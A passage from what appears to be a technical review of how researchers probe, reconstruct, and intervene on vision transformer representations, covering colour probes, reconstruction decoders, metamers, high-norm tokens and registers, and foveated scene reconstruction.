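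A related objection applies to the evidence on high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues trained one position probe and one reconstruction probe for both kinds of token, then compared their scores on each kind. Baxevanakis and colleagues also trained shared probes. About 98% of the tokens are normal, so training fits the weights almost entirely to them. If high-norm tokens store colour in a different format, these probes would miss it. Training a separate reconstruction probe only on high-norm tokens would show whether they do. The classifiers that revealed global information seem to have had this advantage, because Darcet and colleagues trained them specifically on high-norm tokens. Until someone trains a reconstruction probe in the same way, the results show only that these tokens don't hold local information in the usual form and probably hold less of it.

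A probe's success can also be misleading, because the probe can learn associations of its own. Even a single linear layer can have enough weights to do this. The reconstruction probe for the largest DINOv2 model has 588 × 1,536 weights, more than 900,000. If stop signs are nearly always red in the training images, a probe can predict red for any token that encodes "stop sign", whether or not the token contains any information about colour.

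Control tasks help to detect this. The researcher randomly assigns an invented colour to each kind of object, so that all dogs are "green" and all buses "violet", and trains the same probe to predict these colours. If the probe gets 80% of the real colours right and 75% of the invented ones, its success could come mostly from recognising objects and learning which colour goes with each. That explanation is much less plausible if it gets only 20% of the invented colours right. Testing the probe on objects in unusual colours, such as a blue stop sign, shows more directly whether it predicts the colour in the image or the object's usual colour.

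Simpler controls are useful for particular questions. For position, Baxevanakis and colleagues used a baseline that always answers "the centre", and found that the error of 6.38 cells in OpenCLIP-B was larger than the baseline's. Gizdov and colleagues used shuffled labels as a similar baseline for detecting blur. For colour by location, one could train a probe on only the cell's position in the grid, to measure how well position alone predicts colour, since the top of a picture is often blue.

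Control tasks cannot show whether the network uses the information a probe finds. For example, the encoder adds position information at the start, so a probe may recover it at the end only because later layers never removed it. To find out whether anything depends on that information, researchers have to alter the tokens and observe how the output changes.

### What encoders register of faint patterns

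Some information disappears so early that no probe could find it. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, tested for this in 45 models without training a probe at all. They gave each encoder two images, one plain and one with a faint striped pattern, and measured the angle between the two resulting states:

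D = (1/π) arccos( (F₁ · F₂) / (‖F₁‖ ‖F₂‖) )

F₁ and F₂ are the encoder's complete feature maps, each written out as one long vector. D is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A pattern that rotates this vector by 9 degrees gives a D of 0.05. Ordinary image files round pixel values too coarsely to store very faint patterns, so the researchers modified the models to accept finer values.

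They varied the contrast and width of the stripes and compared the results with human detection thresholds. If an encoder had human-like sensitivity, D would be about the same for all patterns that people can only just see, and would rise with contrast around that level. No model followed the human curve closely. DINOv2 came nearest overall and, like people, responded most to stripes of intermediate width. OpenCLIP's responses were very inconsistent across widths.

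For some models, D was 0 for most patterns near the human threshold. This is stronger evidence that the information is absent than a failed probe is, because no decoder can distinguish two images that produce the same state. However, D ignores the length of the vectors, so a decoder could still distinguish the images if their vectors differed in length. A D above 0 means that a decoder could in principle distinguish the images, but later layers may not respond to such a small change.

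The results were less regular for colour than for brightness. People see faint colour differences best in broad stripes, but the encoders' responses to red-green and yellow-violet patterns showed no such advantage for broad stripes. Haun's model of human vision includes a steeper loss of detail for colour than for brightness, and these results suggest that one can't assume the same of an artificial encoder.

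D covers the entire feature map, so it doesn't show whether a faint pattern near the edge of the image changes the state as much as the same pattern in the middle. Researchers could test this with Cai and colleagues' method by moving the pattern across the image and measuring D at each position.

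## Reconstructing images from internal representations

A probe predicts one chosen property, so it can reveal only what the researcher thought to test for. Reconstruction covers colour, detail and layout together. The researcher trains a second network to turn an encoder's internal state back into a picture, then compares that picture with the original. The picture is easy to inspect, but it may contain colours and details that the internal state did not specify.

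### From tokens back to pixels

Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, used a simple form of the method. They froze each encoder E, so that its weights could not change. They then trained a decoder D on 115,000 photographs to minimise the squared difference between each photograph x and its reconstruction:

L = average of ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

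The decoder was tested on photographs it had not seen in training, because a decoder that receives every token at once can overfit as easily as a probe given the same input. An encoder that turns a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 tokens of 768 numbers produces 150,528 values, as many as the picture contains across its three colour channels. The equal count doesn't guarantee that the tokens preserve everything. Allakhverdov and colleagues point out that the ratio of token values to picture values was the same at every resolution they tried, yet the reconstructions were better at higher resolutions.

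The decoder has access to all the tokens, so it can use information that attention has moved away from its original patch, but the reconstruction doesn't show which token held that information.

To check for uneven content, a researcher can average the error at each location *p* over N test images:

e(*p*) = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ(*p*) − x̂ᵢ(*p*)‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction of image xᵢ. Each quality needs its own map, because a reconstruction may keep the coat's outline but lose its colour. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) measures colour and spatial changes separately, using CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look to people, for colour and greyscale copies for spatial change. Papers on reconstruction usually report whole-image averages rather than maps, most often using one of two scores.

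Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely a reconstruction matches the original, pixel by pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared error), in decibels (dB). A score of 20 dB means a typical error of 10% of the full range, and 30 dB means about 3%. *Unified Latents (UL)* (2026) notes that reconstructions scoring 20 dB or less look different from their originals, particularly in fine detail.

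The other score, rFID, measures realism. A separate network summarises every picture, and rFID is the distance between the summaries of the reconstructions as a group and those of the originals. A lower score is better. rFID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original, so a decoder that returned all the original photographs, but each for the wrong input, would get a perfect score of 0.

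### Colours that come from the decoder

Suppose a patch at the edge of the street is equally likely to be red or green, and the encoder's state contains no information about which. The patch's RGB value is either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0).

A decoder trained on squared error does best by outputting the average, (0.5, 0.5, 0), a dull olive. Its squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 whichever colour the patch has. A generative decoder, trained to produce realistic pictures, instead picks one of the two vivid colours. It is right half the time, with an error of 0, and wrong half the time, with an error of 1² + 1² = 2, so its expected error is 1.0.

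| Decoder | State records the colour | State is silent about the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Right colour, error 0 | Olive, error 0.5 |
| Generative | Right colour, error 0 | Vivid colour, wrong half the time, expected error 1.0 |

The factor of two holds in general. If the possible pictures for a given state have variance *v* around their average, the average has an expected squared error of *v*. A picture drawn at random from the possible ones has an expected squared error of 2*v*, because it and the true picture vary independently around that average. The randomly drawn picture looks more convincing but is worse evidence about the state, since it is just as vivid whether or not the state recorded the colour.

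Squared error doesn't remove the problem. If 95% of coats of a certain shape are red and the rest are green, a squared-error decoder with no information about the colour gives (0.95, 0.05, 0), which is nearly pure red. Its expected error is only about 0.1. A dull result such as olive can also mislead, because the patch may really be olive.

The better the decoder, the weaker a good reconstruction is as evidence of a rich internal representation. *Generative AI for Multimedia Communication* (2025) explains the principle for data compression. If the sender and receiver share a model of which pictures are likely, the sender can leave out whatever the model can predict. In the ideal case, the information the code itself must carry approaches zero.

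Allakhverdov and colleagues learned a linear map from an encoder's tokens for greyscale photographs to its tokens for the same photographs in colour. When they applied the map to new greyscale photographs and decoded the results, skin, trees, grass and sky came out in the right colours. The researchers take this as a sign that the encoder organises information about the world in a way that a linear map can use. The result also shows that a reconstruction can have correct colours even if the encoder received none. The method worked best on things whose colours are easy to predict, so it would be little help with something like a coat, which could be almost any colour.

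### Testing for guesses

The most direct control is to change only the colour of one region. A researcher could recolour a red coat green, pass both pictures through the encoder and decoder, and compare the results. If the coat is red in both reconstructions, the colour came from the decoder or from other parts of the scene. Repeating the test with random colours across the image would map where reconstructed colours change with the real ones.

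Another control measures how well a decoder can do without the region. The researcher covers the region with grey before the picture enters the encoder, and trains a separate decoder to rebuild the full picture from the resulting states. Removing only the region's own token would not be enough, because attention may have copied its contents elsewhere. The share of the guessing error that the region's own information removes is then

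S(*p*) = 1 − e_full(*p*) / e_covered(*p*)

For a patch of lawn, the error might be 0.010 with the region visible and 0.011 with it covered, which gives S = 0.09. The lawn looks right in the reconstruction mainly because it can be predicted from its surroundings. For the coat, errors of 0.02 and 0.08 would give S = 0.75, which would be good evidence that the state holds information from the coat itself.

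The decoder for covered pictures needs separate training. *DA-VAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder, a paired encoder and decoder, whose code has a base part and a detail part. Replacing the detail part with random values lowered accuracy from 28.53 to 23.67 dB and distorted faces and text. The decoder uses the detail part, but the drop probably exaggerates how much information that part holds, because random values are unlike those the decoder was trained on.

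In *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder on the average of 23 layers of the DINOv3 encoder. Leaving out a single early layer then lowered reconstruction quality by up to 3 dB. A decoder trained on random selections of layers lost less than 0.5 dB in the same test. Most of the original loss therefore came from giving the decoder an unfamiliar input, rather than from losing information that only that layer held.

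If a generative decoder makes random choices, researchers can also decode the same state many times as a control. In the example of the red or green patch, the decoder would produce both colours about equally often if the state didn't record the colour, and the same colour every time if it did. Consistent results don't prove that the state recorded the colour, since a decoder trained on images where every stop sign was red will also make a blue one red every time. Many current decoders produce just one picture per state, so a researcher could instead train several decoders from different random starting weights and look for places where their pictures differ.

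### Realistic and accurate reconstructions

Much of the recent work on reconstruction comes from engineers who build image generators. A representation autoencoder pairs a frozen encoder, trained for some other purpose, with a new decoder. A generator can then produce encoder states, which the decoder turns into pictures. Zheng, Ma and colleagues introduced this design in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025). They trained the decoder to reduce differences in pixels and general appearance, and to produce reconstructions that a second network, trained to detect them, would classify as photographs. This last aim makes the decoder more likely to produce a realistic guess than a blurry average.

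Zheng and colleagues reported an rFID (lower is better) of 0.49 for DINOv2 and 0.16 for MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches. SD-VAE, an autoencoder trained to compress and rebuild images, scored 0.62. They concluded that even small frozen encoders preserve enough low-level detail for a decoder to reconstruct the image.

DINOv2 looks worse when judged by pixel accuracy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared both scores in *DecQ* and reported a somewhat worse rFID for the DINOv2 system than Zheng and colleagues did. The typical errors given here are calculated from the PSNR.

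| System | rFID | PSNR | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.61 | 26.90 dB | 4.5% |
| Frozen DINOv2 with a trained decoder | 0.69 | 19.13 dB | 11.1% |
| DecQ | 0.47 | 22.76 dB | 7.3% |

SD-VAE and the DINOv2 system produce almost equally realistic reconstructions, but the DINOv2 system's mean squared error is six times as large. Wang and colleagues report that its pictures lose texture and shift in colour. They suggest that DINOv2 is less sensitive to colour and texture because its training rewards it for producing similar states from differently altered copies of a picture. Some of the error may come from the decoder, since training it to produce realistic pictures can make them less accurate. A decoder trained only on squared error would give a fairer estimate of what the states contain.

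The scores can also change when the encoder's states stay the same. Zheng and colleagues improved rFID from 0.58 to 0.49 just by using a larger decoder. When Du and colleagues trained on random layers, accuracy rose from 27.04 to 27.52 dB, but rFID worsened from 0.18 to 0.42. A larger decoder may extract more information from the states or be better at guessing missing details, and we can't tell which from rFID.

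Allakhverdov and colleagues used their decoders to compare encoders. SigLIP learned by matching pictures with captions, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, predict hidden parts of pictures and match its own outputs for different views. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals than those from SigLIP at all four resolutions tested. The researchers think the added training objectives explain this, although the two encoders also learned from different selections of data. They judged closeness by comparing the states that two encoders, CLIP and SigLIP2, produced for the original and the reconstruction. An encoder that doesn't register small differences in colour can't detect when a reconstruction loses them, so the results are more useful for ranking encoders than for measuring how much colour each one kept.

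### Detail in the earlier layers

The last layer may also be the wrong place to look. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, added together the tokens from several layers of a 24-layer DINOv3 encoder and trained a decoder on the sum. The sum has the same size as one layer's output. Accuracy rose steadily as they included earlier layers:

| Layers added together | PSNR | Typical pixel error |
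|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (the usual method) | 18.93 dB | 11.3% |
| Last 2 | 19.44 dB | 10.7% |
| Last 4 | 20.50 dB | 9.4% |
| Last 8 | 23.30 dB | 6.8% |
| Last 23 | 27.03 dB | 4.5% |

The mean squared reconstruction error with 23 layers is less than a sixth of the error with the last layer alone. A linear classifier trained to name the main object did about equally well on both, with 85.24% and 85.39% correct. Object recognition accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of an image's appearance has become hard to recover by the last layer.

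Du and colleagues estimated each layer's contribution by adding the layers in many random orders and averaging how much each one improved the reconstruction. The five earliest layers contributed most. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that one common training objective makes colour and texture harder to recover with linear probes from the deeper layers of large models.

Wang and colleagues' system, DecQ, recovered some of the missing information with only eight extra tokens, which draw on four layers of the encoder, both shallow and deep. This more than halved the squared error of reconstructions from DINOv2. Eight tokens can hold little separate detail about 256 patches, so part of the gain may come from broad properties of the image. In the paper's examples, DecQ recovers background colours, fine textures and text more accurately.

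In all these experiments, the decoder may read layers that the rest of a working system doesn't use. If the robot's steering depends only on the last layer, detail that survives only in the third layer cannot influence it directly. Singh and colleagues' result also doesn't prove that the last layer has lost the detail completely, since it may store some of it in a form that their decoder failed to learn.

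Singh and colleagues raised their best result from 27.04 to 29.13 dB by training the decoder for longer and on more pictures, without changing the encoder. Reconstruction error is therefore only an upper limit on how much the internal state leaves undetermined about the image, and a better decoder can lower it. Comparing the decoder with an equally well-trained one for covered pictures would show how much of the gain came from better guessing.

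### How tokens carry colour

Allakhverdov and colleagues also investigated the form in which SigLIP2 stores colour. They took 1,024 photographs, swapped the red and blue values of every pixel, and compared each token *f* before the swap with the corresponding token *f*\* after it. They then looked for a single matrix Q that would turn one into the other at every location:

*f*\* ≈ Q*f*, with QᵀQ = I and QQ = I

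The first condition means Q preserves lengths and angles. The second means applying Q twice restores the original token, just as swapping red and blue twice restores the picture. A matrix like this leaves some directions unchanged and reverses others. For a toy token with one number for brightness and one for redness minus blueness, Q would turn (0.6, 0.3) into (0.6, −0.3).

The researchers applied Q to the tokens of new photographs and decoded the results. The pictures looked nearly identical to reconstructions of photographs whose pixels had actually been swapped. In a similar experiment, they reduced the blue in each picture by 10%. Applying the resulting linear map up to twelve times removed more and more of the blue, as expected.

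The decoder had trained only on ordinary photographs, yet it reproduced the unnatural colours of the colour-swapped ones. This is good evidence that the colours came from the encoder's state and not from what the decoder learned in training. One matrix worked across the whole grid, which suggests that SigLIP2 stores colour in much the same form everywhere. Colour may still be more precise in some places than others, because a token with only a rough record of colour could use the same form. The swap changed every region at once, but recolouring one region at a time would show whether each location's colour is recorded separately.

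A single channel of an autoencoder's internal code can affect both colour and layout. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* finds that, in autoencoders trained to rebuild pictures, changing one channel shifts the decoded picture's colour in a consistent direction, and a large enough change also alters the shapes. By analysing how colour responds to all the channels together, the paper finds one direction for brightness and two for opposing pairs of colours, much like the three channels in Haun's model of human vision.

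### Pictures that produce the same state

Researchers can also recover a picture from an internal state without a trained decoder, by adjusting pixels until the encoder produces that state. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* to find metamers of artificial networks. They started from random noise, as in the work on peripheral vision, but adjusted it to match a network's response to a photograph at one chosen stage. They accepted a result only if its response matched the original photograph's far more closely than the responses to two random photographs match each other, and if the network put the result and the original in the same category.

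People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did well on metamers from early stages but were close to chance on those from the last stages of all ten standard networks tested. Many of these looked like noise, although the networks classified them as reliably as they did the photographs. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. In adversarial training, a network learns from pictures altered to fool it. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the findings as showing that this training narrowed the gap between networks and people most but did not close it.

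If two different images produced exactly the same internal state, that state would have lost whatever distinguishes them, but Feather and colleagues' metamers produced only closely matching states. Even a correlation of 0.99 between two states leaves about 2% of the variance unshared, and a decoder might find useful information there.

Feather and colleagues' results suggest that decoded pictures look natural partly because of how the decoder was trained. Many different pictures can produce nearly the same late-stage response, and only some of them look like photographs. Training on photographs steers a decoder towards those, but nothing similar steers a search that starts from noise. The comparison is loose, because Feather and colleagues studied different networks from the ones in the decoder experiments.

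Later studies show that the search method affects how recognisable metamers are. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that pictures matched to several networks at once can look natural. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search. For standard networks, the late-stage pictures it produced were much easier for other networks to recognise than ordinary metamers, even though they differed more from the original photographs. A network can therefore have both recognisable and unrecognisable metamers for the same photograph, so one noise-like example doesn't show what most of the network's metamers look like.

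Failure to reconstruct an image this way is also weak evidence about what the representation contains. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that reconstruction from CLIP by optimisation was unstable and often produced a single flat colour. Allakhverdov and colleagues reconstructed images from other CLIP models using trained decoders, so the flat colours may reflect a failure of the optimisation more than a lack of image information in CLIP.

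Metamers, which are different images that produce the same internal state, could test what an encoder represents at a particular location. In a street scene with a red coat, a researcher could let the search change only the coat. If it found a green coat that left the encoder's state unchanged, the state would contain no information about which of those two colours the coat had. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that the state distinguishes them, because the search could have missed a match.

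### Rebuilding a scene from blurred surroundings

The decoders discussed so far were attached to already trained encoders that received the whole image. Some models instead learn to reconstruct a scene from incomplete views, as the brain may do when it extrapolates from the centre of gaze. *How Predictive Reconstruction and Fixation Integration Create High-Resolution Vision from Sparse Samples* (Maruya, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) describes two such models. The work is available only as a poster abstract from a vision science conference in May 2026, so many details of the design are missing.

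For their first comparison, Maruya and colleagues trained two versions of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. ViT-Blank received pictures with some patches blanked out, while ViT-Blur received pictures with those patches blurred. Both learned to rebuild the full picture and were then tested on resized ImageNet photographs. ViT-Blur had the lower error at every masking ratio and network depth. At a masking ratio of 0.99, its mean squared error was about 0.01, compared with about 0.06 for ViT-Blank, and it recovered colour and overall structure much better.

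The abstract doesn't give the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, these errors correspond to typical differences of 10% and 24%. If pixel values were spread evenly over that range, always answering 0.5 would give an error of 1/12, or about 0.08. ViT-Blank was therefore probably doing little better than guessing, which is understandable because masking 99% of a picture with 256 patches leaves two or three.

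Maruya and colleagues call the advantage of blur unsurprising. A blurred patch still shows its average colour and rough layout, so ViT-Blur did not have to predict either. The experiment mainly shows how much a coarse view of the surroundings contributes. The abstract doesn't report the error of the blurred pictures themselves, which is needed to work out how much the network added. If that error were 0.011, the network would have contributed almost nothing, whereas if it were 0.03, the network would have removed two thirds of it.

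The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the networks' internal states. Mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.749 for ViT-Blur, 0.707 for ViT-Blank and 0.626 for control networks, which the abstract doesn't describe. The differences were largest at high masking ratios and in shallower networks. Learning from blurred surroundings apparently produced states more useful for recognising objects. However, a label for the whole picture gives little information about colour or detail at any particular location.

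*Masked Image Modeling as a Framework for Self-Supervised Learning across Eye Movements* (2024) used a similar design earlier. It compared hiding random patches, hiding everything outside a central circle, and blurring the image more strongly with distance from the centre. It measured error only where the input was masked or blurred. This is sensible because a model can score well on the sharp region just by copying it.

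### Combining four fixations

Maruya and colleagues' second model, trained on ImageNet, processes each picture over several fixations. Each view is sharp at the centre and increasingly blurred and coarsely sampled towards the edge, following the magnification of the visual cortex. A vision transformer processes the current and earlier views, and a recurrent network then combines them into a map that it carries from one fixation to the next. The recurrent network also uses a signal about the eye movement to put each view in the right place.

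Recurrent networks of this kind, called convolutional GRUs, compute a gate *u* between 0 and 1 for each value in the map. In the standard form, the update is

new value = (1 − *u*) × old value + *u* × proposed value

The map keeps what it held before when *u* is near 0 and takes on new information when *u* is near 1. It could therefore preserve fine detail about the shop sign after the model has moved its fixation to the coat. A decoder uses the combined information to produce a picture of the whole scene, and a learned policy chooses the fixations that most improve this picture.

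The reconstructions improved over four fixations and reached a mean squared error of about 0.008 on test pictures. Comparing this with ViT-Blur's 0.01 doesn't show how much the four fixations add, because the models had different training data and inputs. The abstract doesn't give the error after one fixation, or after four at random positions, so it is unclear how much of the model's accuracy comes from combining views and how much from choosing them well.

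*AdaGlimpse* (2024), a full paper, describes a related system that also learns where to look and how large an area to take in. Its decoder predicts the whole image from the combined glimpses. For both systems, separate errors for the areas viewed closely and those seen only coarsely would be more informative than one average.

### Does the filled-in surround belong to the system's content?

Suppose Maruya and colleagues' model fixates on the shop sign, receives the coat as a red blur, and produces a picture of a red coat with buttons. The colour came from the input, but the model predicted the buttons, so the picture is wrong if the coat has a zip.

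When a researcher attaches a decoder to a trained encoder, a mistake like this is the decoder's, because the encoder's state may have specified nothing about buttons. But in Maruya and colleagues' model, the decoder is part of the system, whose task is to produce a picture that matches the scene. The buttons are therefore part of the system's output and can misrepresent the scene.

Under Harding's error test, an internal state misrepresents the coat if it leads later stages, working normally, to treat the coat as having buttons when it has none. A false output alone is not enough. The finished picture may therefore fail the test, because the abstract describes no later stage that uses it. The recurrent map is a better candidate, since it influences how the model handles the next view.

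One could test this by showing the model many scenes in which its early prediction about the coat is wrong, then letting it look directly at the coat. If traces of the buttons remained in the next reconstruction, the false prediction would have affected later processing. If the model recovered as quickly as it does without an early prediction, there would be less reason to say the map had represented buttons. A stronger test would be to change only the part of the map that appears to encode the buttons.

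Even if the filled-in detail passes, the scene may not look evenly sharp to the model. Maruya and colleagues measure success by squared error, which is lowest on average when the model predicts the mean of the possibilities. If the model can't tell whether the coat has buttons or a zip, it should produce a blur. A generative decoder would produce a crisp image and could make the whole scene look detailed, but its expected squared error would be higher. A low squared error is therefore poor evidence that a model reproduces the human impression of uniform detail.

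Maruya and colleagues suggest that people miss a change when the new scene is still statistically consistent with the brain's internal reconstruction. This could explain why someone overlooks a new brick in a wall. It fits less easily with the virtual reality experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which many observers missed the loss of all colour from the edge of view, because a colourful centre with a completely grey surround is very unlike an ordinary scene. Perhaps the slow fade let the observers' internal reconstructions adjust, but the abstract by Maruya and colleagues reports no comparison with human observers that could support this. On his Kriegeskorte Lab page, Maruya writes that one of his aims is to test whether such models predict change blindness, and that he also plans to compare their internal states with neural data.

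## Removing or altering parts of a representation

Probes and decoders may show that the robot's encoder keeps the colour of a coat at the edge of the street, but they don't show whether any later step depends on it. The most direct way to apply Harding's use test is to remove or change part of a state while the system is running. If a probe can read the coat's colour but removing that colour from the state changes nothing, there is little reason to say that the system represents it.

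Removing colour information may have no effect on a task even when the model represents the colour. The tokens that began as patches of pavement may hold a second copy, so that removing either copy alone changes nothing. The task may also not require the colour.

### Deleting, averaging and swapping

The simplest intervention is to delete a token or set some of its numbers to zero. Setting one number to zero can also change the others, because transformers rescale tokens before most steps. Suppose a token's first number is 40, which is almost the same for every image, and its second is 3, which represents redness. Rescaled to a length of 1, this token becomes (0.997, 0.075). If a researcher sets the 40 to zero, rescaling turns the 3 into 1, about 13 times its usual value of 0.075. The output may then become much less accurate, even though the deleted number contained almost no information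 about the image.

Replacing a number in the representation with its average over many images keeps the constant part and removes only what varies between images. But the average may be a value that no image produces. If an encoder uses +1 for red coats and −1 for green ones, the average over equal numbers of each is 0, a value the later layers have never received for a coat.

A researcher can instead swap in the state the model produced for another image. The combination may still be one the model would not normally produce, for example if the coat's tokens come from a picture of a green coat while the surrounding tokens still hold information about a red one. A swap also transfers every difference between the two pictures, so it isolates colour only if they are otherwise identical.

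### Moving the high-norm tokens

Probes suggested that high-norm tokens hold less information about their own patches than other tokens do, and more about the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang and colleagues intervened on the neurons that produce these tokens, which are units in the step of each layer that processes every token separately, after attention. In a medium-sized OpenCLIP model, the norms rose sharply after this step in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently high values at the high-norm positions.

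To find such neurons automatically, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions in a set of images. They kept the ten neurons with the highest averages in OpenCLIP, and 45 in a large DINOv2 model. They then chose a new position, copied each neuron's highest activation to it, and set that neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm appeared at the chosen position and disappeared from the others. Editing randomly chosen neurons in OpenCLIP did not have this effect, even with equally high values.

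The high norms can also be moved to a position outside the image. Jiang and colleagues added one extra token, initially all zeros, and moved the high norms into it without retraining the network.

| Model | Segmentation score, before / after | Depth error in metres, before / after | Objects located without labels, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 48.2 / 49.1 | 0.387 / 0.378 | 32.2% / 53.8% |
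| OpenCLIP | 40.2 / 40.3 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 30.8% / 30.9% |

The segmentation and depth scores improved only slightly, as expected if the high norms had affected a few tokens in plain background. Locating objects without labels depends on comparing all the tokens with each other, so a few unusual ones can harm it more. None of these scores measures whether the freed tokens regained the colour and texture of their own patches. Repeating the patch-reconstruction probe on those tokens would test this.

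CLIP models can misclassify an object if someone has written the name of another object on it. The researchers also moved high norms onto the patches with writing in about 1,000 photographs of this kind, which cut the rate at which the writing misled CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the writing in the picture cut it to 7.6%. This is good evidence that the classification no longer depends on what a patch shows once its token acquires a high norm, although the states may still contain some trace of the writing.

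### Does the network need the unevenness?

When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons in OpenCLIP to zero without moving the high norms elsewhere, ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. On its own, this result would suggest that high-norm tokens hold information about the image that the network needs to classify it.

A further experiment counts against that interpretation. The researchers kept the neurons at zero but added one fixed entry to the mixture that each token receives in attention:

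output = Σ pᵢvᵢ + p′v′

Here vᵢ is the vector that token i contributes, called its value, and pᵢ is its weight. The extra value, v′, and the vector that helps set its weight, p′, were averages over 1,000 images, so both were the same for every image. Accuracy returned to 71.3%.

A constant can't hold information about a particular image. OpenCLIP therefore seems to need somewhere to direct attention, perhaps because attention weights must sum to 1 even when a token has little use for information from the others. Yet Baxevanakis and colleagues trained probes that could recover global information from the high-norm tokens of a similar OpenCLIP model. These tokens evidently hold that information, even though the network can classify just as accurately, on average, without them.

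Results are similar for networks trained with such a constant from the start. Marouani and colleagues found that a learned constant in the attention step reduced high norms in DINOv2 about as well as registers did, and gave the best overall results, particularly for segmentation. In a 7-billion-parameter model described in *DINOv3*, the constant did not remove high norms completely, and registers worked better. Neither result suggests that a good encoder has to lose the content of some patches. But both concern only the loss at high-norm tokens, and earlier experiments found uneven content in networks without such tokens.

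### Removing features from registers and high-norm tokens

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, used finer interventions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few items, called features, from a long list. It computes the feature strengths f from the original vector x, then rebuilds an approximate copy:

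x̂ = Wf + b

The researchers trained separate autoencoders on register tokens, on the patch tokens with the highest norms, and on all tokens together. Each autoencoder was trained to copy its input accurately using few features. The researchers then removed five features from the copy, inserted it into the network and measured how much the network's later states changed. The table shows this change as a drop in cosine similarity.

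| Autoencoder trained on | Five most active features removed | Five least active features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patch tokens | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, standard model | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times as important as high-norm features for keeping the representation stable. This is hard to accept as a claim about particular features, because removing the least active ones did almost as much damage (second column).

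The design may explain why. Each autoencoder used six features per token, according to the paper's summary. If the researchers chose the five least active features from those six, the two sets of removed features have four in common. If they chose them from features that were already at zero, removing them changed nothing, and the entire 47.05% came from replacing the original token with an imperfect copy. The copies of registers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals, which corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees.

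Inserting the copy with all its features intact would separate these effects, but the paper reports no such control. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, avoid the problem in a different experiment by adding only the change to the original state h:

h′ = h + decoded(edited features) − decoded(original features)

Whatever the autoencoder fails to copy then stays in the state.

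Varma and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not depend on the autoencoder. Similarity fell by about 0.01 when they replaced one of the four registers with an average, but by about 0.50 when they replaced two. Changing a single part can therefore miss something that the network depends on. With two or more registers replaced, the same five features became the most active for every image, so the researchers suggest that registers mainly stabilise the computation. This partly fits the finding that a constant can replace high-norm tokens, but in that case replacing registers with a true average over images should have done little harm. The researchers don't explain what they averaged over.

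The comparison with high-norm tokens is weaker still. All the results come from layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model, with and without registers. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in larger models, so the "outliers" that Varma and colleagues studied, the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms, may be ordinary patch tokens with slightly higher norms than the rest. Even with the autoencoder trained on all tokens, the drop in the standard model was only 0.65%, so the small effect may have little to do with high norms.

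### Texture or global information?

Varma and colleagues also propose that high-norm tokens act as a "texture sink", holding background texture so that it interferes less with other processing. Darcet and colleagues' earlier, competing account is that these tokens hold information about the whole image. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) adopts the earlier account and uses sparse autoencoders to look for the features that hold global information in CLIP.

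The evidence for texture comes mainly from captions. For each feature, the researchers asked Gemma 3, a vision-language model, to describe the nine patches that activated it most. The captions for the high-norm tokens mostly mentioned background and texture. But a caption describes the pixels at a token's position, not the information the token holds. If a token on a lawn held the information that the picture contained a spaniel, Gemma 3 would still describe a patch of grass. The researchers checked the captions by comparing the features with concepts in CLIP, and got similar results. This gives the captions some independent support, but it doesn't solve the problem that the model tested may have no real outliers.

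The results on moved tokens favour the global account. In the large DINOv2 model, Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to identify an image's category from a single token. Accuracy was 84.5% from both a high-norm token and the extra token outside the image, compared with 73.3% from a normal token near the centre. The extra token had no patch of its own and so no local texture to store.

Both accounts could still be partly right, because one token can hold both kinds of information. To decide between them, researchers could take a large model with clear outliers and train separate texture probes on high-norm tokens and on normal tokens from equally plain patches. If the texture account is right, the probes should do at least as well on the high-norm tokens as on the normal ones. Researchers could also show Gemma 3 the whole images that activate each feature. If the images share a subject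 but the patches at the active positions don't share a texture, the feature is probably global.

Swapping high-norm tokens between images would test what information the network uses from them. A token from a picture of a dog on grass could replace one in a picture of a bird on grass and, in a separate test, one in a picture of a dog on sand. If the network's later states changed more when the animal differed than when the background did, that would support the view that these tokens hold information about the whole image.

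### Removing image tokens from vision-language models

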